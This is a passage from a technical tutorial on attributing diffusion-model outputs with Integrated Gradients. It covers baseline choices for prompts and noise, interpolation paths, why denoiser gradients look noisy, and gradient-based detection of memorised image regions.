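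The null prompt is a stronger candidate for representing absence, in the sense that the caption is unknown, because it replaces the real caption for some of the pictures in training, usually 10% according to *Scene Graph Conditioning in Latent Diffusion* (2023). *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) shows that if training succeeds, the denoiser's prediction under the null prompt is the prediction for pictures in general.

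However, this training drops whole captions, never single words, so the model learns a representation of "no prompt" but not of "no word here". Some language models do learn a representation of a missing word, because they are trained to fill in masked words and the mask token comes to stand for missing information at one position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable. With the null prompt as the baseline, the path for an image generator starts at an input seen in training, but scores for individual words still depend on mixtures that training did not cover.

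### Dividing guidance among the tokens

The null prompt has another advantage. Guidance already compares the prediction with the prompt to the prediction with the null prompt, and IG can divide exactly that difference among the tokens. Fix the noisy image $x_t$ and write the guidance direction as

$$d_t = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Both predictions are arrays with one value for every position and channel of the latent. Apply IG to each value separately, with $c$ as the input and $\varnothing$ as the baseline. Token $i$ then receives an array of scores with the same shape as the latent:

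$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,t,\varnothing+\alpha(c-\varnothing)\big)}{\partial c_i}\,(c_i-\varnothing_i)\,d\alpha$$

The product inside the integral sums over all the numbers in the token's embedding. Completeness holds for every value in the array, so

$$\sum_i A_i = d_t$$

Substituting this into the guidance formula of Ho and Salimans gives

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + (1+w)\sum_i A_i$$

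The guided prediction is therefore the null-prompt prediction plus one contribution per token, each multiplied by $1+w$. Plotting the magnitude of $A_i$ at each position gives one map per token, whereas MagicFusion's method gives a single map for the whole prompt.

A single number per token is often more convenient. Projecting each array onto the guidance direction gives shares that add up to 1:

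$$s_i = \frac{\langle d_t, A_i\rangle}{\lVert d_t\rVert^2}, \qquad \sum_i s_i = 1$$

If the latent had only two values, with $d_t = (3, 4)$, and "monkey" contributed (3, 0) and "hat" (0, 4), their shares would be 9/25 and 16/25. A token whose contribution has a negative dot product with $d_t$ gets a negative share, and the other shares then add up to more than 1. Applying IG to the single output $\langle d_t, \epsilon_\theta\rangle / \lVert d_t\rVert^2$, with $d_t$ treated as a constant, gives the shares directly.

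This division covers only the prompt's direct effect at one step, since $x_t$ still comes from a run with the prompt. Another path between the same endpoints would give different arrays with the same sum. If the user has written a negative prompt, guidance compares the prompt with that text instead of $\varnothing$, so the baseline must be the negative prompt for the sum to hold.

### Padding tokens

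A baseline can also keep the prompt's length by replacing each word with a padding token. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) does this for a model that takes text and images as input. It replaces only the user's words and leaves the template and special tokens unchanged.

Padding, though, is meant to fill space, not to represent a missing word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares it with the mask token in a language model by measuring how close the output is to zero at each baseline. For sequences of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, the two were nearly equal, at 1.36 and 1.40.

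In some image generators, padding carries the content of the prompt. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests six generators with 500 prompts and ten seeds per prompt. The researchers generated pictures from the encoder's outputs for the words alone, and for the padding alone. They filled the remaining positions with "clean" padding, made by encoding a prompt of only padding tokens. They then compared the results with normal pictures using KID, a distance between two sets of images.

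| Model | Words only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-UNet | 7.37 | 0.48 |
| LDM | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| Flux | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.02 | 31.09 |

In LLaMA-UNet, pictures made from the padding alone were closer to the normal pictures than those made from the words alone. The text encoders in LLaMA-UNet and LDM, an early latent diffusion model, were updated during image training, while the other models' text encoders stayed frozen. The researchers think this training taught the two encoders to store information in the padding. In LLaMA-UNet, most of that information is just after the words. Pictures made from the first fifth of the padding had a CLIP score of 0.30 for agreement with the prompt, compared with 0.17 for the third fifth.

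Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use padding differently. Their padding tokens have no useful content when they leave the text encoder, but they gain some inside the denoiser, where text and image tokens exchange information. When the researchers replaced Flux's word tokens with clean padding before every attention block, pictures generated from the prompt's own padding still had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the normal ones, compared with 0.46 for clean padding alone. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the picture was cosy but did not match the prompt well.

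The baseline's padding should come from a separate prompt without words. In LLaMA-UNet, padding from the prompt's own encoding would keep much of the prompt's content, making the word scores too small. Padding from an empty prompt avoids this, but it may still not be neutral in Flux, because replacing "hat" with padding removes a word and also gives the denoiser one more place to store information.

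### A contrasting prompt, or many prompts

If the baseline for "monkey with red hat" is "monkey with blue hat", blue stands in for the absence of red. Both prompts are ordinary inputs, so both ends of the path are the kind of input the model was trained on. The scores explain why the hat is red rather than blue, but not why there is a hat.

The usefulness of IG here depends heavily on the layer. The raw word embeddings of the two prompts differ only at the colour word, so IG assigns that word the entire difference in output, a number we could get by just running the model on both prompts. At the encoder's outputs, "hat" also differs, because it comes after the colour word and its embedding now includes information from that word. IG can then show how much of the difference reaches the denoiser through each position.

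IG pairs embeddings by position, so it can pair unrelated words when the prompts differ in length. With "red hat" and "dark green hat", it pairs "hat" in the first with "green" in the second. *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* (2026) addresses this problem in image blending with FLUX-2, a newer Flux model, by matching similar tokens before mixing them. The same matching step could prepare a baseline for IG.

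If no single contrast is obvious, the baseline can be a whole collection. Expected Gradients, one of the variants listed in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), draws many baselines from the data and averages the scores:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\big], \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[F(x')\big]$$

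In the colour example, averaging over (0, 0) and "blue" gives scores of (0.5, 3). They add up to 3.5, which is the difference between the output, 3, and the average baseline output, −0.5. Absence now means an average prompt from the collection. "Hat" would score lower with a collection of fashion captions than with a collection of landscape captions, because hats are already common in fashion captions. Every baseline is the kind of input the model was trained on, provided that IG is run on each baseline separately and the scores are averaged afterwards. Averaging the embeddings first would produce a single baseline that doesn't correspond to any prompt.

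### Points between two prompts

IG evaluates the model along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so it is not enough for the two endpoints to resemble the training data. A point halfway between two prompt embeddings may not be an embedding that the text encoder would produce for any text.

Points along the path can fail partly because of their length. If two embeddings of length 1 are at right angles, their midpoint has a length of about 0.71. *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion produces corrupted pictures when an embedding's length falls outside a certain range. A path from the zero baseline is especially likely to leave this range, since it passes through every length from zero to that of the full embedding.

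He, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion* that a mixed prompt also leaves the layout too free. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate series of seven pictures between pairs of prompts. Between "an apple" and "a bed", the pictures passed through a messy sketch that resembled neither. The researchers show that mixing embeddings is equivalent to mixing what cross-attention takes from the text, and cross-attention has limited control over layout. When they copied the self-attention inputs of one generation into another, the second picture took on the layout of the first. Copying the cross-attention inputs did not have this effect.

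Related prompts, such as "a dog" and "a cat", work better, though even then most of the change can happen in a short stretch of the path. The noise may also cause part of the problem, because He and colleagues interpolated between two starting noises and two prompts at the same time. *Which Way from B to A* (2025) fixes the noise to study the embeddings alone. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), however, successfully uses the mixtures to change pictures gradually.

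For IG over the whole sampling chain, a path that passes through a sketch distorts the scores without breaking completeness. One token can get a large negative score for turning the apple into a sketch, and another a large positive score for turning the sketch into a bed. The scores still add up to the correct total, because the total depends only on the endpoints. Uneven change causes a numerical problem. If the output changes only between $\alpha = 0.61$ and $\alpha = 0.64$, a sum over 20 evenly spaced points misses the change entirely because no point falls in that range. The completeness check does catch this error.

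The first problem affects single-step IG less because the noisy image stays fixed, so a mixed prompt can't develop into a sketch over many steps. But the mixed embeddings are just as unlike the ones the denoiser was trained on.

A curved path can avoid some of the bad points. For any smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input, the general formula is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

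and completeness still holds. The straight line has one property that a curve can lose, which is that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values, in both input and baseline, always get equal scores.

Researchers who study classifiers have the same difficulty. *Denoising Diffusion Path* notes that images along an IG path often fall outside the training distribution, and uses a diffusion model to correct this. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a path through more plausible images can still cross regions where the gradient is noisy. Despite its name, *Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate paths for explaining other models, not image generators.

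### Baselines for the starting noise

If the input is the starting noise, a baseline of zeros is unlike almost anything the denoiser receives at the first step, even though zeros seem a natural way to represent absence and are the most probable value of a Gaussian distribution. For a 512 by 512 picture, Stable Diffusion's starting latent has 16,384 numbers, and the vector length of a random draw is nearly always within 3 of 128, while a latent of zeros has length 0. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) also shows that the most likely latent lacks characteristics that the generator needs.

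Another random draw is a familiar input, and it turns the question into a contrast: why did this noise put the monkey on the left when that noise put it on the right? The straight line between two draws is still a poor path. At its midpoint the length is about 91, again far outside the usual range. A better choice is the curve

$$\gamma(\alpha) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi\alpha}{2}\right)x'_T + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi\alpha}{2}\right)x_T$$

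where $x'_T$ is the baseline noise and $x_T$ the actual noise. If the two draws are independent, every point on this curve has exactly the distribution of ordinary starting noise, although the picture can still change abruptly along the way.

Averaging over many random draws works better for noise than for prompts, because the sampler already defines a distribution of noise to draw from, while a collection of prompts has to be chosen. The scores then account for the difference between the output for this picture and the average output for the same prompt.

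### A blurred picture as the baseline

The closest precedent in image generation comes from super-resolution, where a network turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one in a single pass. In *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, Gu and Dong (2020) designed their method to find which input pixels such a network uses to generate the detail in one patch.

For a network $F$ and a small picture $I$, they used $D(F(I))$ as the output, where $D$ is a simple edge detector that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels within a 16 by 16 patch. They chose this over brightness because brightness mostly reflects the brightness of the same spot in the input.

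Their baseline is a blurred copy of the picture. It keeps the colours and the brightness but loses edges and textures, so absence means missing detail. The path removes the blur gradually:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = \omega(\sigma - \alpha\sigma) \otimes I$$

Here $\omega$ is a Gaussian blur of the given width and $\otimes$ applies it to the picture. The blur's width falls from $\sigma$ at $\alpha = 0$ to zero at $\alpha = 1$. The general path formula then gives the scores, and about 100 points along the path were enough.

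Gu and Dong compared the blurring path with a straight path from a black baseline. Along the straight path, the picture only gets brighter. Its edges are fainter at first but always present, so no picture on the path lacks the detail in question. They also found that the gradients saturated along the straight path. On the blurring path, the detector's output rose sharply over one part, and the gradients there contributed most to the scores.

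They used the maps to compare networks on 150 difficult pictures. They measured how widely a map spreads as $(1-G)\times 100$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Across 48 networks, the correlation between spread and the quality of the result was above 0.8. FSRCNN, an early network, had a spread of 0.8 and a quality of 20.30 decibels, while the more recent SAN had a spread of 18.6 and a quality of 22.55 decibels. Some networks departed from this trend. For example, EDSR and RRDBNet had the same quality, 20.96 decibels, with spreads of 3.0 and 13.4. The networks drew on distant pixels mainly for regular stripes and grids, and seldom for people or animals.

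The correlation makes the maps plausible, but testing whether the highlighted pixels matter would require changing them. The choice of baseline transfers more readily to other settings. Gu and Dong removed only the information they were asking about. In a prompt, a vaguer word might serve the same purpose as the blur. Replacing "monkey" with "animal" to give "animal with hat walking" keeps most of the scene and removes only what is specific to the monkey.

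### A masked prompt as the baseline

The method of Aswal and Hudelot for diffusion language models, from October 2026, is closer to a denoiser with a prompt. They obtain the activations without the prompt by putting mask tokens in its place, with the partly written text $X_t$ unchanged. If $a$ and $a'$ are a layer's activations with and without the prompt, the scores at step $t$ are

$$(a-a')\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

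The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the arrays. In the basic version, $F_t$ is the summed log-probability of the words the model has generated so far.

Replacing $X_t$ with the noisy image and the masks with the null prompt gives the division of guidance above. The one difference is that in deeper layers, the positions of the generated words already contain information from the prompt, so they differ between $a$ and $a'$ and receive part of the credit. The prompt tokens' scores alone then no longer add up to the prompt's effect.

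Aswal and Hudelot tested completeness at 72 combinations of layer and step. With 1,000 points on the path, the sum of the attributions was off by at most 0.8%. Their experiments used only 12 points, which they say kept the error within tolerance.

They applied the method to DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters, on three tasks. In the first, the model had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was right in 91% of cases where the answer was yes and 36% where it was no. The attributions had almost the same average depth for both answers, 7.02 for yes and 7.01 for no, out of 24 layers. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the gap in accuracy, that the two answers draw on the prompt at different depths of the network.

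The second task required following a chain of facts among distractors. The correct chain received 15 percentage points more credit than chance would predict when the model answered correctly, and 14 points more when it answered wrongly, so the errors did not seem to come from using the wrong facts. In the third task, the model filled in the missing middle sentence of a story. The new sentence matched the original better when the surrounding sentences received more credit, but only in the later steps.

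The mask baseline plausibly resembles the model's training inputs, since the model learned by filling in masks. The resemblance is stronger for single positions than for the whole pattern. Late in the process, the baseline combines a fully masked prompt with a nearly finished answer, which random masking rarely produces. Aswal and Hudelot treat the scores as hypotheses, to be confirmed by changing the model's activations and observing what happens.

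## Why do the gradients look like noise?

A heatmap of a denoiser's gradient can look like static for three separate reasons, which need different remedies. The input contains noise, the derivatives of deep networks are generally irregular, and gradients through the whole sampling chain involve multiplying many Jacobians.

Noise in the input is most visible in the attribution map when the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Suppose a denoiser cleans a plain wall of $N$ pixels by averaging them. The gradient of a cleaned pixel with respect to each noisy pixel is then $1/N$, which gives a flat, sensible map. Gradient times input and IG from a baseline of zeros both give $x_j/N$, where $x_j$ is the value of noisy pixel $j$, so their maps show the noise.

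Denoisers have the same irregular derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues saw in classifiers. They are also deep networks, and their training rewards correct outputs, not correct derivatives. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives across denoising steps, so the irregularities compound over 30 steps.

Even a perfect denoiser's gradient is easy to misread, though, because it measures something other than importance.

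### What an ideal denoiser's gradient measures

The denoiser with the lowest squared error outputs the average of all clean images that could lie behind the noisy image $x_t$, each weighted by its probability:

$$\hat x_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t], \qquad p(x_0\mid x_t)\;\propto\; p(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

A small change in $x_t$ leaves the candidate images as they are and only changes their probabilities. Differentiating the logarithm of the probability gives

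$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_0\mid x_t) = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,(x_0-\hat x_0)$$

Candidates that differ from the average in the direction of the change become more likely, and those on the other side become less likely. The derivative of the average is therefore

$$J=\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[x_0(x_0-\hat x_0)^{\top}\mid x_t\big] = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)$$

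The Jacobian is the covariance of the possible clean images, multiplied by a factor set by the noise level. Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025) prove this form of the result in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*.

If the output is a weighted sum of pixels, $F = w^{\top}\hat x_0$, its gradient at pixel $j$ is the same factor times the covariance between clean pixel $j$ and $F$, taken over the images that are still possible. The saliency map therefore shows which parts of the picture are not yet determined and vary with the output. If every image still possible at some step has the same hat on the monkey, the hat's pixels have a gradient of zero, even though the noise at those positions may be the reason there is a hat.

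Such a map can look like a good explanation without being one. *Spatially Adaptive Noise Injection* (Lavda, Falkiewicz et al., 2026) uses the same identity to decide which pixels should get fresh noise at each sampling step. It links high uncertainty with edges and textures, and low uncertainty with smooth backgrounds. A heatmap that traces the outline of the hat may therefore only mean that the outline's exact position is still uncertain.

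### A world with two images

The smallest possible example has one pixel and two clean images, $+1$ and $-1$, which are equally likely. The noisy value is $y = x_0 + s\,n$, where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise and $s$ is the noise level. The ideal denoiser and its slope are

$$D(y) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{s^2}\right), \qquad D'(y) = \frac{1-D(y)^2}{s^2}$$

A quantity that is either $+1$ or $-1$ and has mean $D$ has variance $1-D^2$, so the slope is again the variance times a factor set by the noise. With $s = 0.5$, the values are:

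| Noisy value $y$ | Denoised value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.9993 | 0.005 |
| 1.5 | 0.99999 | 0.0001 |

At $y=0$ both images are equally plausible and the slope is at its largest. At $y=1$ the slope is close to zero, even though $y$ is what makes the denoiser's output almost exactly $+1$. IG from 0 to 1 gives 0.999, the whole change in the output. The baseline of 0 works well here because it is the only value that carries no information about which image is correct.

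The table also shows that noise in the input affects the gradient even when the gradient isn't multiplied by the input. The values 0.5 and 1.5 are both ordinary noisy versions of $+1$, one standard deviation to either side, but the slopes at those values differ by a factor of nearly 3,000.

### The same world, run to the end

In this notation, the deterministic sampler goes from noise level $s$ to a lower level $s'$ by

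$$y' = D(y) + \frac{s'}{s}\,\big(y-D(y)\big)$$

and the derivative of one step is

$$\frac{dy'}{dy} = \frac{s'}{s} + \Big(1-\frac{s'}{s}\Big)D'(y)$$

The first term shrinks every change by the same proportion. The second is large where the denoiser is uncertain. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) derives the same split for image generators in general, into a uniform contraction and an amplification through the denoiser's Jacobian that is stronger in some directions than others.

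Now take a chain of five steps through the noise levels 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the steps:

| Step | Factor if the start is 0 | Factor if the start is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| 1 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.125 | 8.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.125 to 0 | 64 | below $10^{-50}$ |
| Product | 850 | below $10^{-50}$ |

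The final image is nearly a step function of the starting noise. A start of 0.003 ends at 0.99. If the starts have a standard deviation of 2, only about one in 800 ends more than 0.01 from both images. The slope at 0 grows without limit as the steps become smaller and more numerous. In the exact solution, every positive start ends at $+1$ and every negative start ends at $-1$.

A coarse IG sum can be badly wrong for a function like this. The output changes by 2 between starts of $-2$ and 2, so the score should be 2. With 20 evenly spaced points, one falls exactly on 0 and the sum is 170, while with 21 points none falls near 0 and the sum is 0. The completeness check detects both errors, but getting within 5% of the correct score wherever the points fall takes about 2,200 points, far more than IG usually needs.

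### How much of this happens in real generators?

Real images leave most of the space of possible pictures empty. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) argues that this is enough to produce large gradients. The deterministic chain preserves probability, so a region of starting noise must be as probable as the region of pictures it becomes. Pictures in the gaps between common kinds of image are very improbable, so a small patch of noise has to stretch over a large gap. The paper demonstrates this on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, then tests Stable Diffusion 3.5 by converting pictures back into starting noise and regenerating them. The regenerated pictures were further from the originals where the chain amplified small changes more. This is a correlation, and the conversion introduces errors, but it suggests that a widely used generator also has regions with large gradients.

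*A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) locates the steepness late in the chain. For data in separate clusters, it bounds the total amplification by the exponential of a quantity that accumulates over the steps. The part of that quantity due to the distance between clusters can dominate near the low-noise end, as the factor of 64 does above. This is an upper bound, so the amplification for a particular picture may be far lower. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) studies a related process that applies an exact denoiser repeatedly at a fixed noise level. In that process, the boundaries run through the saddle points between the peaks of the noisy images' probability density.

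But many differences between pictures are gradual, such as the angle of a hat, and for these the chain need not be steep. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) proves that if the clean images form a smooth surface in the space of all pictures, changes pointing away from the surface shrink to zero by the end of the chain, while changes along it approach finite, nonzero limits.

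Its experiments are consistent with this. In a model of handwritten digits, about 100 eigenvalues of the Jacobian near the end of the chain were clearly separated from the rest. For a model of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per picture), the researchers computed the Jacobian of the whole map from noise to image. Random changes to the starting noise barely changed the picture, while changes along the three most sensitive directions altered it slightly but coherently. These were small models whose training paired each noise sample with a nearby picture, and the theory does not directly cover rectified flow, so larger generators may be less smooth.

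Together, these results suggest that a gradient through the whole chain is close to zero in most directions and substantial in a few, and that it jumps abruptly where the picture changes from one kind of thing to another. A single pixel of the starting noise behaves almost like a random direction, so pixel-by-pixel heatmaps of that noise show the few directions that matter poorly.

### How far trained denoisers depart from the ideal

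The covariance of two pixels does not depend on their order, so an ideal denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric. Nudging noisy pixel $j$ must change clean pixel $i$ exactly as much as nudging $i$ changes $j$. A covariance matrix also has no negative eigenvalues, so no nudge to the input can move the output in the opposite direction. Violations of either rule are errors in the network, and measuring them does not require knowing the true distribution of images.

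Hen and colleagues measured the Jacobian of a denoiser trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, using 50 noisy pictures at each timestep. It was far from symmetric, and its lowest eigenvalue was negative. They repeated the measurement with artificial data from a 256-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, for which they could calculate the exact denoiser. A small network trained on samples from this mixture also had an asymmetric Jacobian with a negative eigenvalue.

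They also tested whether the errors matter in practice for image restoration, where a diffusion model fills in what a blurred or incomplete photograph lacks. Some restoration methods multiply each correction by the denoiser's Jacobian. In the artificial world, this generally gave the best results with the exact denoiser, but with the trained one the Jacobian's errors made the results worse. In tests on 30 ImageNet pictures, keeping the direction the Jacobian gave and taking the correction's length from a calculation without it worked better than either using the Jacobian for both or dropping it. So the trained Jacobian contains real information about images mixed with error, and the direction it gives seems more reliable than the length.

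Lavda and colleagues run into the same problem when they estimate each pixel's variance from derivatives. Some estimates come out negative, which is impossible for a variance, so they replace these with a tiny positive number. They report negative estimates only where the true variance is close to zero. If so, the error is most prominent in the settled parts of a picture, where an ideal gradient would be zero. A heatmap rescaled to fill its colour range would show mostly error in those parts.

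Guidance removes one of the two rules, that the Jacobian has no negative eigenvalues. With the formula of Ho and Salimans, the Jacobian of the guided prediction is $(1+w)J_c - wJ_\varnothing$, where $J_c$ and $J_\varnothing$ are the Jacobians with the prompt and with the null prompt. This is still symmetric if both parts are, but it can have negative eigenvalues even for ideal denoisers, because it is then a weighted difference of two covariances.

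A good model can have large gradients. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) compared three SiT transformers trained on ImageNet: SiT-S, the much larger SiT-XL, and SiT-XL trained with an additional technique called REPA. They estimated the Jacobian's ten largest eigenvalues at 19 noise levels, using 100 pictures at each. The models that generate better pictures had larger eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle steps, and guidance at a scale of 4 widened the gaps. The models' average denoising errors were indistinguishable. The researchers attribute the difference in eigenvalues to SiT-S producing similar pictures from all inputs near $x_t$, while the better models turn small differences into distinct pictures.

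They then changed the eigenvalues through training to see whether picture quality would follow. One version of SiT-S learned to respond more strongly along the directions in which its own predictions were wrong, which tend to be the directions with large eigenvalues. Another learned to respond less to random changes. The score is FID, a distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better:

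| Training of SiT-S | FID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.8 |
| Stronger response along its own errors | 54.4 |
| Weaker response to random changes | 56.1 |
| Both | 52.4 |

Each change helped, and the two together helped more. This is good evidence that an ordinary denoiser's gradient includes a response to random changes that contributes nothing to the picture, since pictures improved when training suppressed it. But at ten times the weight, FID rose to 63.2, worse than with ordinary training, so too much suppression does harm.

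### A use for the gradient: finding memorised regions

Because the gradient measures what is undecided, it can help detect memorisation. Diffusion models sometimes reproduce parts of their training pictures, such as a watermark or a product photo. In a memorised region only one clean image is possible, so the covariance collapses and the denoiser's output no longer reacts to its input. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find the copied pixels.

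An earlier method, by Gwangho Kim and Sungyoon Lee, looked at the diagonal of the Jacobian, which measures how much each clean pixel reacts to its own noisy version. But a small diagonal entry is ambiguous. When the denoiser averages a plain wall of $N$ pixels, the diagonal entries are only $1/N$ although nothing is memorised. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the diagonal for the null prompt or for an earlier version of the model. Mahajan and colleagues instead add up each row of the Jacobian, separately for each channel of the latent. The sum is the response of one clean pixel when all the noisy pixels get slightly brighter together. For the wall it is $N \times 1/N = 1$, and for a memorised region it is near 0. (They multiply the predicted clean image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ first, so that a plain average gives exactly 1.)

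A simple model shows when this works. Let all $N$ pixels of a region share one unknown brightness, with standard deviation $\tau$ before the denoiser receives the noisy picture, and let $r$ be the ratio of noise to signal. The row sum is then

$$g = \frac{N\tau^2}{r^2+N\tau^2}$$

With 100 pixels and $r=1$, an ordinary wall with $\tau=1$ has a row sum of 0.99, while a nearly memorised wall with $\tau=0.05$ has a row sum of 0.2. At the last step of Stable Diffusion, where $r$ is about 0.04, the nearly memorised wall's row sum is also 0.99, so the difference disappears. It also disappears at very high noise, because both sums fall towards 0.

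To check this on trained networks, the researchers computed complete Jacobians. They trained a diffusion transformer on 70,000 photographs of faces, after pasting a watermark into a tenth of them and including 20 pictures 100 times over. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 they used prompts already known to trigger copies. The median row sums were:

| Region | Face model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
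| Ordinary pictures | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Copied part of a picture | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Copy of a whole picture | 0.45 | 0.54 to 0.58 |

In the face model, each row for an ordinary picture was a small smoothing filter centred on its own pixel. So real denoisers can behave much like the ideal one in this respect, despite the errors that Hen and colleagues found.

On partly copied pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the regions found by row sums overlapped the true ones by 96.9%, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method. Accuracy depends on the noise level, as the formula predicts. The map was accurate at step 15 of 50, but at the final step it was no better than marking the whole picture.

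The failures also fit the theory. When the test included ordinary pictures, where the correct answer is an empty map, the overlap fell to 61.9%. The row sum measures whether the clean image is settled, and memorisation is only one possible cause. Plain studio backgrounds, for example, had low row sums because they are predictable. Mahajan and colleagues added a preliminary test at step 5 that decides whether the picture contains any copied content, which raised the overlap to 97.5%.

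In the paper, summing the absolute values of each row instead of the signed values raised the median from 0.97 to 1.51 on ordinary pictures from the face model, so the rows contain many negative entries that cancel positive ones in the signed sum. Some of these negative entries may be genuine, since covariances can be negative. But the absolute sum separated copied from ordinary pixels less well in nearly every test. Many saliency maps take absolute values before display, and this result suggests adding the signed gradients over a region before doing so.

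### Averaging, more path points, and text

SmoothGrad reduces irregularity in gradients by averaging them over noisy copies of the input, but it suits denoisers poorly because it adds noise beyond the level the timestep indicates. Late in the chain, that level might be a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixels range from $-1$ to 1, SmoothGrad noise at 10% of the range has a standard deviation of 0.2 and brings the total to 0.22, more than double the indicated level.

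Averaging also changes the result when the derivatives are regular. In the two-image world at $s=0.5$, the gradient at $y=1$ is 0.005. SmoothGrad with noise at 20% of the range gives 0.16, about thirty times as much, because some of the noisy copies fall near the boundary, where the gradient is larger.

Redrawing the noise avoids the mismatch with the timestep. This method mixes the clean image with fresh noise at the same level and averages the gradients over many draws. For the image $+1$, the average is 0.27, and about 92% of that comes from the 16% of draws that fall below 0.5. The average is a valid measure of how sensitive the denoiser typically is to noisy versions of this image, but it is a poor guide to the particular $x_t$ that the sampler went through. Redrawing the starting noise of a whole chain leads to a different picture each time, so the result describes what the model typically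 does with a prompt and no longer explains one image.

Using more path points improves the estimate without changing what IG measures. For IG at a single step, the ordinary sum for the path from 0 to 1 gives 0.90 with 20 points and 0.98 with 100, which is close to the exact 0.999. The whole chain may need thousands of points, though finding the jump and placing points more densely around it would reduce that number.

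A correct total does not make the individual scores stable, however. If the output jumps by $\Delta F$ at one place on the path and is flat everywhere else, IG reduces to

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta F\;\frac{(x_i-x'_i)\,n_i}{\sum_j (x_j-x'_j)\,n_j}$$

where $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary at the crossing point. A single point on the path determines how the credit is divided. Another baseline, even one that leads to the same final picture, can cross the boundary elsewhere and divide the credit differently.

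Differentiating with respect to the text removes the most visible kind of noise, because prompt embeddings contain no random noise and adding up the scores within each token smooths them further. The gradient still depends on $x_t$. For an ideal denoiser, a derivation like the one above gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial c} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_0,\ \nabla_c \log p(x_0\mid c)\ \big|\ x_t, c\big)$$

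A word can affect a given step only if the clean images still possible at that step differ in how well they fit the prompt. This may partly explain why Skierś and colleagues found the largest text gradients at the noisiest steps.

We can model a prompt in the two-image world as a number $c$ that shifts the odds between the images, so that $D(y)=\tanh(y/s^2+c)$. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $1-D^2$, which never exceeds 1, while the derivative with respect to $y$ reaches 64 at the last step of the chain above. At a single step, text gradients are therefore much less prone to extreme values than image gradients.

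Over the whole chain, the gradient with respect to the prompt can be very large or close to zero, depending on the starting value. For a start of 0 and $c=0$, the direct effects of the five steps add up to 3, but the total effect is 1,665 because later steps amplify the prompt's early influence just as they amplify the noise. For a start of 2, the total effect is practically zero. With the seed fixed, the final image is also nearly a step function of the prompt. Stopping the derivative after a few steps makes the values less extreme but leaves out much of the total effect.

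The average output over seeds changes smoothly with $c$, at a rate of about 0.78, but this rate is hard to estimate by averaging gradients from a limited number of seeds. With 100 seeds, there is a 73% chance that all 100 gradients are below 0.01, and otherwise a few enormous values determine the result. Generating pictures at two values of $c$ with the same seeds and comparing the average outputs is more reliable and requires no gradients.

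## What does it cost to compute these gradients?

In 2022 Tang and colleagues wrote that gradient methods "prove intractable" for Stable Diffusion because every pixel needs its own backward pass through all the timesteps, so they built their maps from attention weights instead. Their count is correct for finding the derivative of every pixel with respect to every input by working backwards. But people usually want either the scores of all words for one region or the heatmap of one word, and neither needs a separate backward pass for every pixel.

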